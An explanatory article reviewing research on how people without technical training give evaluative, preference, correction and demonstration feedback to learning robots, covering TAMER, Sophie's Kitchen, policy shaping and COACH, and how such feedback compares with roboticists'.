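# Robot feedback from people without technical training, and how their judgement compares with roboticists'

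## What it means to judge a robot, and who counts as a lay person

Some robots learn part of their behaviour from people. A person watches the robot and says what was good or bad, picks the better of two attempts, pushes the arm onto another path or takes over the controls, and software uses this feedback to change what the robot does next. Robotics researchers want this to work for lay users, meaning people with no training in robotics, machine learning or programming. Lay users will share homes, wards and workshops with robots, mostly without a roboticist (a person trained to build or program robots) in the room. There is no single answer to whether they judge robots as well as roboticists do, because judging involves several abilities and there are several ways to measure how well someone does it.

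### Four abilities

A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a desk might pass over an open laptop. For *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) staged much the same scene with a real arm and had participants push the cup away from the laptop while the arm was moving.

The laptop's owner, watching from a chair, may notice that something is wrong. That takes everyday knowledge about coffee and keyboards, and attention at the right moment. Finding the cause is harder, because different faults look the same from the chair. The camera may have missed the laptop, the software may have registered it but been trained to give laptops no importance, or a loose joint may have let the arm drift. The owner can propose a repair ("go round it", "use a cup with a lid") without knowing the cause, but it may fix only today's symptom. Giving feedback that improves the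 robot is a separate task, because after the push, the score or the spoken remark, the arm has to keep clear of the laptop, including next week when the laptop has moved.

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, define terms that help separate noticing a problem from diagnosing it. A failure is a departure from normal or correct behaviour, an error is the internal state of the system that leads to it, and a fault is whatever put the system into that state. In their example, poor lighting (the fault) causes a face recognition error, which makes the robot fail. Their model treats understanding a failure and solving it as separate stages, and they cite research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists. Lay users have even less information and, as *Helping or watching it happen* notes,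 must often infer the cause from the robot's visible behaviour alone. Van Waveren's dissertation, *Towards Automatically Correcting Robot Behavior Using Non-Expert Feedback*, examines what they can still contribute when a robot's plan fails.

A person can notice a robot's mistake and correct it sensibly without giving useful feedback. Losey and colleagues describe someone who pushes a robot arm down because it is carrying a cup too high, but tilts the cup in the process. A robot that learns from every aspect of that push may learn to tilt cups. The researchers tested two learning rules with twelve people. One rule updated the robot's estimate for every aspect of the task that the push had changed, and the other updated it only for the aspect that had changed most. When both the height and the cup angle needed correcting, the second rule left the robot closer to the intended behaviour. When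 only the height was wrong, the second rule gave better results for the angle but worse results for the height. The same people taught under both rules, so how well the robot learned from their pushes depended partly on the software.

### From feedback to behaviour

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it senses. In most of the systems discussed here, the robot learns this rule, often by reinforcement learning, and the learning is driven by a reward, a number that marks how good an action or outcome was. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning which actions to take in which situations so as to maximise the reward. The learner isn't told the right action, so it has to try actions and find out which ones lead to reward. The effect of an action may come late, as when a slightly crooked grip spills the coffee ten seconds later.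 Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, give a small example in which the agent receives −0.04 for every step and +1 or −1 at the end. An agent that maximises the total will look for a short route to the good ending.

A robot in someone's home has no ready formula for its reward, unlike a program playing a board game, where the rules supply one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that writing such a formula can be as hard as solving the task itself. The robot therefore estimates the reward from people's feedback. A person watches it act, and the interface records something measurable, such as a button press, a slider position or a sentence. Software uses the record to update a reward model, and the robot then adjusts its policy to score well on that model. The person takes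 part only in the first of these steps and usually sees nothing of the rest until the robot moves again.

Losey and colleagues write the reward as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of task features, each scaled between 0 and 1, such as the cup's tilt or its height above the table, and θ holds the weight of each feature. The last term subtracts a penalty for u, the effort the person applies, since people would rather not push at all. Only the person knows θ, so each push gives the robot evidence about it.

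That works only if φ contains the thing the person cares about. If nobody gave the robot a feature for distance from laptops, no setting of the weights expresses "keep away from the laptop", and the software may attribute the push to something else. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a similar ambiguity in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. If a person guides the arm through the whole movement once, that example could fit a wish to protect the laptop or a liking for upright cups or curved paths equally well. They therefore let the person teach the missing feature separately, by starting with the arm above the laptop and moving it outwards until the distance feels comfortable.

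### Forms of feedback

| Form | In the coffee example | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Presses a "bad" button, or gives the run 2 out of 10 | A judgement on a steady scale, with no need to know a better path |
| Preference comparison | Sees two runs and picks the one that went round the laptop | Attention to both runs, and a sense of which difference matters |
| Correction | Pushes the arm aside, or says "go round the laptop" | A better alternative to this run, and a way to express it |
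| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand or remote control from start to finish | Enough skill to do the whole task through the robot's body |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls as the cup nears the keyboard | Constant watching, a decision in time, then steering |

Comparisons are popular because, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes, people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that comparisons can also arise without any special set-up, when a person shares a room with a robot and sees it do the same job several times. The drawback is that when both runs are bad, a comparison still marks one as better.

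Demonstration and correction can look alike, because a person may hold and move the robot's arm in both. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes them by their starting point. A demonstration is made from scratch, and learning methods generally treat it as the best behaviour by that person's standards. A correction starts from an imperfect run and only has to improve on it. For example, someone who pulls a cup of coffee away from a keyboard is not showing the robot the best way to carry it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, writes that a correction may be only an acceptable recovery.

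The timing of a person's intervention is itself informative. Wang analysed 876 corrections by 120 people. Comparing the corrected path with the original was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the robot's motion before the intervention helped predict when people would correct it. Wang also warns that the decision to step in is subjective and does not always match the robot's actual success or failure.

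### Who counts as a lay user

Domain experts fall between lay users and roboticists because they are skilled in the robot's task but not in robotics. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) gives healthcare workers and industrial workers as examples. Some of them have a scientific or technical education, but they tend to have little or no background in robotics or programming. A nurse may well be better than a roboticist at judging how a robot should hand a cup to a frail patient, but worse at judging why its gripper slipped.

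Published studies use looser labels. "Non-expert" often means only that the person had not met the researchers' own method before:

- Bobu and colleagues called participants non-experts if they did not know the new algorithm. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers caution that the results speak to that population and not to the general public.
- All ten participants in the first experiment by Losey and colleagues had technical backgrounds, as did eleven of the twelve in the second.
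- In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), a "novice" was someone who had never used that particular system. Of the 31 participants, 24 came from a faculty of engineering.
- *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018) had skilled manufacturing workers in view and recruited science and engineering students to stand in for them. The researchers dropped three people from the analysis for being non-technical novices and not students.

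Studies of human-robot interaction rarely report whether their participants have technical training. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference, covering 2006 to 2022. They found no information about participants' experience with computers or robots in 504 of them. Only 71 gave a field of study, a professional background or programming experience. Of those, 50 included engineers, computer scientists or other technical people, and 15 included anyone without an engineering or computing background. A good result from a technically educated sample shows what technically educated newcomers can do, but we don't know how much of it carries over to people without that education until someone tests them. Readers therefore need to check who the "lay" participants were in each study.

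### Three yardsticks for "as well as"

Suppose a lay user and a roboticist both judge a hundred runs of the coffee robot. A researcher can measure how often the two agree, or check each person's judgements against ground truth, an independent measure of what the robot did, such as a log of the cup's position. The researcher can also train one robot on the lay user's feedback and another on the roboticist's, and see which carries coffee better.

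Agreement with a roboticist is the easiest measure to collect, but using it assumes the roboticist is correct. If a lay person and a roboticist both watch from the front, where the cup seems to clear the laptop, they will agree that it did, even if the log shows that the cup passed over a corner of the keyboard.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scripted every run, so they knew which attempts would fail without correction. Sixty people from a university community each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could push the arm whenever they saw fit. The arm was set to succeed in a quarter of its attempts for half of the participants and in three quarters for the rest. With the poor robot, people missed 11% of the coming failures and made needless corrections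 in 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the good robot, the figures were 3% and 10%, although the researchers had expected people to trust it too much and miss its mistakes. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. A person's accuracy in this sense depends on the robot they are watching, so a score measured with one robot may not hold for another.

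The same experiment shows how the accuracy of feedback can differ from its usefulness. A needless correction counts as a mistake when compared with the ground truth, yet it still shows the robot where the shape belongs. A missed correction is worse, because some learning methods treat silence as approval and will count the failure as correct behaviour. Two people with equal error rates could therefore train very different robots. Wang and colleagues argue this but did not measure it. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

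Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, measured how well the robot learned. Forty students, 65% of them in engineering or computer science, taught a robot to recognise household objects over five sessions. The "experts" were the 40% who said they were familiar with robot programming. They showed the robot about six images per object, while the rest showed about four, but the robots' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Accuracy did depend on the learning algorithm. In the last session, robots using one version found 55% of the objects they were asked for, while those using the other, which forgot earlier lessons, found 26%.

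With forty people split between two algorithms, finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups were equal. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, twelve users taught features that came much closer to expert quality than to chance. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but the researchers declined to call the users' and experts' features equally good.

A judgement of a robot can be right or wrong only if there is a fact to check it against. Whether the robot spilled the coffee is a matter of fact, but how close its arm should pass to a person's shoulder is a matter of preference. Metz and colleagues observe that a true reward function might not exist when only subjective and perhaps inconsistent preferences can decide. In such cases the user's own preference is the standard, and a roboticist who would choose a different distance is no more correct.

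Experiments often avoid this by giving participants a preference. Losey and colleagues chose the "true" objective themselves and showed people the desired path beforehand. Bobu and colleagues fixed the dimensions of a comfort zone around a person, one of the features in their study. Such designs test whether people can convey a given aim to a robot, but a participant who taught the distance that felt comfortable to them would have scored poorly if it differed from the researchers' figure. Testing feedback on matters of taste requires comparing the robot's later behaviour with what the same user wanted, and perhaps asking more than once, since Losey and colleagues allow that a person's objective can change from day to day.

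## Training an agent with a good-or-bad button

A person can give evaluative feedback with two keys on a keyboard, one for good and one for bad. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) described a learning method built around such keys. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, where an agent is any program or robot that chooses its own actions. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) extended the method to tasks that move too fast for a person to judge each action separately.

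People had trained machines by approval before TAMER. The technique comes from animal training, where trainers reward an animal each time it gets closer to the behaviour they want. Researchers had tried it on robotic and simulated dogs. In Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual kitchen from 2006, people rewarded a learning agent that also received rewards from the task. A TAMER agent receives no reward from the task. It learns to predict what the trainer will approve of and does that, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. Knox and Stone also gave explicit reasons why people without technical training should be able to teach this way.

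### Why a critic might need less skill than a demonstrator

A TAMER trainer has to watch the agent, judge how well it is doing and send a signal that software can turn into a number. Demonstrating a task means controlling the agent, which the person who wants the task done may not be able to do. Some robots have more motors than a simple controller can handle, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes expertise. Someone who can't fly one may still see that it is flying badly, and Knox and Stone argue that this is enough to give feedback.

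Advice can also be hard to give, because a trainer may know that the agent did badly without knowing why. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, add that the trainer need not say how bad an action was or exactly what went wrong. They write that not everyone is an expert, but "everyone's a critic". TAMER therefore relies mainly on the trainer's ability to notice whether the agent did well or badly.

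In 2008 Knox and Stone suggested, as an intuition, that judging a task takes less thought than doing it. Their experiments tested whether judgements alone are enough to train an agent. They did not compare the effort of training an agent this way with the effort of demonstrating the task.

TAMER also assumes that trainers consider an action's later effects when they judge it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards can come late, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to them, whereas TAMER leaves that work to the trainer. Someone watching a game of checkers, for example, may disapprove of a move because it will lose the game later, even if it loses no piece now. The agent can therefore treat each press as a full judgement of what it has just done, and does not need to look ahead.

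This speeds up learning, but it requires the critic to do more than notice a bad result. Anyone can see that a helicopter has crashed, but recognising which control movement made the crash likely several seconds earlier takes something closer to a pilot's knowledge. Knox, Stone and Breazeal acknowledged part of this burden in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013). The trainer has to convey the right action in each situation, such as turning left at a certain corner, and cannot just reward the agent for arriving.

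### What one press does

The agent runs through the same short loop again and again:

1. It describes each action open to it as a list of numbers, the features f.
2. It predicts the trainer's signal for each action by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results: Ĥ = w · f.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. If the trainer presses a key, it compares the signal h with the prediction and corrects the weights: w ← w + α(h − Ĥ)f. The step size α sets how far one press moves them.
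5. If the trainer presses nothing, it leaves the weights alone.

Suppose the step size is 0.1, the chosen action has the features (1, 0.5) and the weights are (0.1, 0.2). The predicted feedback is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is mild approval. The trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. The weights fall by 0.12 and 0.06, and the prediction for the same action drops to 0.05. Another "bad" would lower it to about −0.08.

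The agent switches to a different action once that action has the higher prediction, so disapproval is what makes it try something new. Because actions share the same weights, each button press also changes the predictions for similar actions that the trainer has never seen. This lets the agent learn from few signals, but it also means that a mistaken press makes the predictions for similar actions less accurate.

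Unlike methods that count silence as approval, TAMER learns nothing from it, since the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

Trainers take time to react, which makes it harder to judge individual actions when the agent acts quickly. A Tetris agent in these experiments made less than one move a second, so a trainer could judge each move while the next piece was falling. In the other task, Mountain Car, the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds and had moved on by the time a person reacted. Because a button press could refer to any of several recent actions, the software divides the credit among them.

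Knox and colleagues based the division on a 1984 psychology experiment by William Hockley, who measured how long people take to search a display and press a button. Almost nobody responds in the first fifth of a second. Most responses follow soon after, with a tail of slow ones. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit

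cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

This is the probability that the trainer meant that action, and the shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a simpler curve in which every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent blends the features of these actions in those proportions and corrects its weights as in the example above. The calculation assumes each press is about a single action. Knox and Stone concede that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over recent events anyway.

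### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, in which a player clears lines by filling complete rows with falling pieces. Five of them knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Nobody told them which features the agent used or how it learned. They could press a feedback key several times for emphasis. Each person did two practice runs before the one that counted, in which the agents cleared about 66 lines on average by their third game.

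Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines per game at its best | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

People's feedback trained agents quickly, but the last three programs in the table eventually played far better than any of those agents. After three games, those three programs had not started to improve, and the relational learner was clearing five lines. The human-trained agents' lead in speed also depends partly on which version of the relational learner they are compared with. One variant had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected it because it soon forgot what it had learned.

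Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspect that the software was the main limit. It modelled a trainer's approval as a weighted sum of 22 features, such as column heights and the number of holes, and corrected the weights in small steps of fixed size. Such a sum may be too crude to capture what a trainer approves of. Some of the high-scoring programs used the same kind of sum, but to represent a way of playing rather than a person's approval. The experiment therefore can't show whether trainers with better judgement would have produced a better agent.

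The experiment also can't show whether the AI specialists were better critics than the others. Knox and Stone separated the groups only to show that people without technical training could use the method, and they warn that a comparison would need more data and tighter controls. One reason is that the two groups received different instructions, which Knox and Stone published. An experimenter read a script aloud to the people from outside computer science. The AI students and postdocs got an email offering a prize of vodka or a meal for the best agent, with the remark that the outsiders "probably can't put up a fight". Trainers in both groups were new to the method, but they had practice and received tips on strategy, such as punishing anything related to an unwanted habit and rewarding a rare good move heavily.

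In the Mountain Car task, nineteen people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. Fifteen of the trainers had a background in computer science. The other four trained agents that performed as well or marginally better. This early result favours lay trainers on the most important measure, the agent's later performance, but four people are too few to show that the groups were equal.

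Differences between individual trainers were clearer. Knox and Stone compared the agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts at the hill and the other over twenty. The average TAMER agent beat the three-attempt version throughout. It beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two performed equally well. Agents from the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those from the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version.

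Mountain Car was a weak test of whether people can judge a task they cannot do themselves, because the AI students and postdocs who gave the feedback had first driven the car, as instructed, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route.

*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) tested TAMER with a much larger group of lay people, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors pressed keys to train agents to play a version of the video game Super Mario. Agents learned from both the 209 adults and the 352 children. This is much better evidence than the earlier experiments that people without technical training can use the button, although the study did not compare the visitors with specialists.

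### The robot Nexi

A Tetris board shows the trainer the whole state of the game, but a person training a robot may see something different from what the robot's software registers. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem when they used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled social robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Nexi had to respond to an object that the trainer could carry around the room. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and the object, and the learning software received only the distance and the angle between them. The robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a slide-presentation remote with one button for +1 and one for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot for safety.

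Knox was the only trainer, so the trial shows what the method can do in the hands of its designer and tells us nothing directly about lay users. Nexi learned five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop close by | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
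| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 |

Several other sessions failed, nearly always because the trainer and the software had different information about what was happening. Most often, the object had left the cameras' range. The software then kept using its last known position, and the trainer couldn't see this.

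Suppose the trainer carries the object from the front of the robot round to its left, out of range, and the robot drives straight on. The trainer correctly presses "bad", since the robot should have turned. But the software still records the object as straight ahead, so it learns that driving towards an object in front is wrong. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

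Timing caused a similar confusion. When Nexi switched actions, there was a delay before its body visibly followed, and a button press during that delay could count towards the wrong action. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see the movement and respond. They also had the robot repeat its previous action whenever several actions had equal predictions, to reduce the number of ambiguous changes.

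Nexi learned "go to" before the alarm was added and the other four behaviours afterwards, in consecutive sessions and in much less time. The alarm doesn't account for all of the improvement, because by then Knox also had half a day's more practice and a better training strategy. Still, the failures show a weakness in the argument for criticism. A trainer watching the robot also needs to be able to tell what it is responding to. Knox knew the algorithm thoroughly and judged the robot's behaviour correctly but still taught it the wrong lesson, and a lay user would have had even less chance of guessing why.

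The trainer also could not see what Nexi was about to do. Knox and colleagues planned to use the robot's expressive features to signal its next action, so that a trainer could disapprove of a harmful action before it happened.

### What came after

The original TAMER is now mainly of historical interest. Its weighted sums could not learn from raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a deep neural network that predicts the trainer's signal from the picture on the screen. Nine people each played two games of Atari Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. Nine more people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful in that time.

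This result supports the claim about criticism and skill more directly than Tetris or Mountain Car did, because most of the trainers produced a better player than themselves. Bowling is easy to judge, though, since anyone can see how many pins have fallen. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, and pressed the key two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore applied feedback to actions up to four seconds earlier. This worked better than the curve based on reaction times, which suits people who judge an action as they see it rather than by its result.

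Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE* that most experiments of this kind had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. For their own experiment, they recruited 50 adults with no prior knowledge of the algorithms or tasks. Each person rated the agent continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing keys. The agent added these ratings to the game's own rewards. Afterwards, a model trained to imitate the person's ratings supplied them instead.

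In two maze games, agents trained by the 50 participants did much better on average than agents trained on the game's rewards alone. Their success rate was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. In a simple bowling game, the methods performed about equally. People who did better on tests of spatial reasoning and reaction speed tended to train better agents, and mental rotation was among the strongest predictors. (The published correlation coefficient, 7.522, must be a misprint, since correlations cannot exceed 1.) Judging evidently takes some skill too, although the study did not compare the participants with roboticists.

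Later researchers also found problems with TAMER's treatment of each press as a fixed verdict. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the ratings from those 50 people and found that the same person often gave similar behaviour very different scores during a session. They therefore compare only ratings given within about five seconds of each other and pool the results across people. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main insight of this line of research is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. COACH, for instance, treats feedback as a judgement relative to what the agent currently does. Knox and Stone (2014) themselves developed a successor, VI-TAMER, that learns from human reward while taking later consequences into account.

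Robotics researchers still use the simple button. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues had 44 people from their own research institute sort crates in a virtual workshop. The participants gave a robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down depending on whether it kept enough distance from people and other robots. Some could open the feedback window whenever they liked, and the rest answered a prompt after every third delivery. The robot followed a fixed navigation program, so the experiment tested the feedback but not its effect on learning.

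Prompted participants gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive, while unprompted participants gave about five each, 78% of them positive. The unprompted ratings corresponded much better to how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues note that the prompts appeared just as the robot completed a task, which may have encouraged a thumbs-up. The question in the prompt was also whether the distance had been "sufficient", and because the robots always stopped before a collision, a person who had felt uneasy could still truthfully answer yes.

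## How people actually use a reward button

Software that learns from a reward button has to assume what a press means. Early systems mostly treated a press like any other reward, as a judgement of what the agent had just done, with praise and blame as equal opposites. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption by watching people teach a simulated robot cook called Sophie, and found that they often meant something else.

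### Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a robot stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and must learn to bake a cake. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and bring an automatic reward of −1.

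The eighteen players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with wide variation, so not all of them were laypeople. They trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message, shown in green, or down to send a negative one, shown in red. Each message had a value between −1 and +1. Clicking on an object first marked the message as being about that object. The learning algorithm ignored this mark, which only showed the researchers what people had in mind. All but one player taught Sophie the task.

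The instructions described every message as feedback, yet many players used the object messages to tell Sophie what to do next. When the robot was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on it. These rewards can't have been praise for progress, since no correct sequence for the cake includes an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Eight players sent fewer than half of their object messages about the last object Sophie had used.

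Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-term value of each action in each situation. After every action, it updates the estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ · max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward, max Q′ is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation, and Sophie's settings were α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf. The player sends +1 to the empty bowl, meaning "take this next". The estimate for putting the flour back rises to 0.3 and the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero, so the robot becomes more likely to put the flour back, even though the player was right about the next step.

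Players also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, and most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and some players said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. The researchers also suggest that people may have given up on negative messages because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Q-learning cannot distinguish encouragement from approval, so a positive reward meant as encouragement after a mistake reinforces the mistake.

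The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, even though the researchers had expected it to fall. Players said they gave more once they realised it was helping, but Q-learning would have benefited more from early rewards. Players were working out how the learner functioned from its behaviour alone. Many noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in jumps, which happens because the results of Q-learning often show only when the agent starts again after a failure. Players also stopped sending object messages when these made no difference.

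### Separate signals for guidance and blame

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that people wanted to communicate more than a single reward signal could convey, and proposed changes to the game. A companion paper, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, focuses on the first change, a separate signal for guidance. A right-click now drew a yellow square around an object. Sophie, the robot, waited 1.5 seconds before each action, and if a square appeared, she chose at random among the actions involving that object. Rewards updated the estimates as before.

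Another change concerned blame. After a clearly negative reward, Sophie lowered its estimate for the action and then also reversed the action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Ninety-seven people without expert knowledge played online, with or without this "undo" response. The guidance experiment was smaller, with fewer than thirty players. Because the two experiments had different players, the results are comparable only within each pair of columns:

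| Average per player | Feedback only | With guidance | Feedback only | With undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Different situations visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the number of actions in the undo experiment (p = 0.095). The players had received no extra training in how to judge a robot. The original software had lost much of the benefit of their knowledge because it gave them no way to express it. One of the researchers also trained twenty agents under a strict protocol, and guidance reduced the number of attempts by 30%, compared with 49% for the ordinary players. The researcher's version of the task was simpler, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

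The third change let players see which actions the robot was choosing between. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at each object involved in its best options, so a long series of glances showed that it had no clear best action. Players who saw these glances gave 48% of their guidance when the robot had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% for players who did not. Knox and colleagues later planned a similar signal for the robot Nexi.

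*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research in which giving people a separate button for motivation made them less inclined to use the reward signal for encouragement.

### Feedback as a label on the action

Extra buttons help only with the meanings that a designer has foreseen. Another remedy is to keep the simple button and change what the software infers from it. If the software adds up rewards over time, a person can mark a mistake properly only by punishing it by more than the total praise for all the good moves that later limit the damage. Policy shaping avoids this by treating a press as a judgement of whether the action was right or wrong in that situation.

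The method also allows for mistaken labels. If C is the probability that a label is correct, and Δ is the number of "good" labels minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is good is

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Cederborg and colleagues set C at 0.7. One "good" then gives a probability of 0.7, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93, while one "good" and one "bad" cancel out to give 0.5. The software multiplies this figure by the probability the agent has learned for the action through trial and error, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A single wrong label therefore influences the agent's choices but doesn't determine them.

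Twenty-six volunteers from a university campus tested the method on the video game Pac-Man. They played for five minutes and then labelled moves in recorded games, in which Pac-Man paused after every move. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy labelled the same moves. The researchers trained agents on each set of labels and averaged their scores over 1,000 games. On one board, agents scored 462 with people's labels, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with none. On another, the scores were 413, 372 and 354, in the same order.

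The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better. It marked a move as bad whenever its own strategy would have chosen differently, even if the move was another way to win, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. Agreement with an expert can therefore be a misleading measure of feedback. The volunteers would have appeared to make many errors when compared with the simulated teacher, yet their labels trained the better agent.

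The volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves on average. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when people had been told that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, so approving all of them would have helped anyway. Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful. The average score was 371 with this instruction and 447 without it.

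### Feedback relative to current performance

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the same action deserves the same response throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't respond this way. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. They rated its behaviour with a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats. Some workers had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, some had an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long route around them, and some had a "good" dog that took the best route.

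Each dog was scripted to behave badly, alright or well on two walks, then to take the long way round on the third. The first step of the third walk received an average rating of +9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The workers were praising improvement over what they had come to expect. Their ratings make sense as teaching, but a researcher who compared them with a fixed answer key would find them inconsistent.

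COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding. It interprets feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of the robot's possible actions in that situation, weighted by how often it currently chooses each one. Suppose a robot can carry coffee over a laptop (value 0), along a wide detour (6) or along a short, clear path (10). Early in training, it chooses the laptop route 90% of the time and the detour 10%, so V = 0.6. Later, it chooses the short path 90% of the time and the detour 10%, so V = 9.6.

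| Route | Value | Feedback early in training | Feedback later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0 | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| Wide detour | 6 | +5.4 | −3.6 |
| Short, clear path | 10 | +9.4 | +0.4 |

The person praises the detour early and blames it later, although their opinion of it has not changed. Policy shaping would count one "good" and one "bad" and put the probability that the detour is right at 0.5, as if the person had given no feedback. COACH makes the detour more likely after the praise and less likely after the blame, as the teacher intended. The table also shows why people praise the short path less once the robot has learned it. In COACH, silence leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the teacher can stop giving feedback.

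In a test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined several skills. The researchers also showed how praise could make a TAMER robot worse. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball. When it later stayed still correctly and received a single, weaker reward, TAMER lowered its estimate of how good staying still was, and the robot drove forward. A co-author did all the training, so the test does not show how well lay users would do with COACH.

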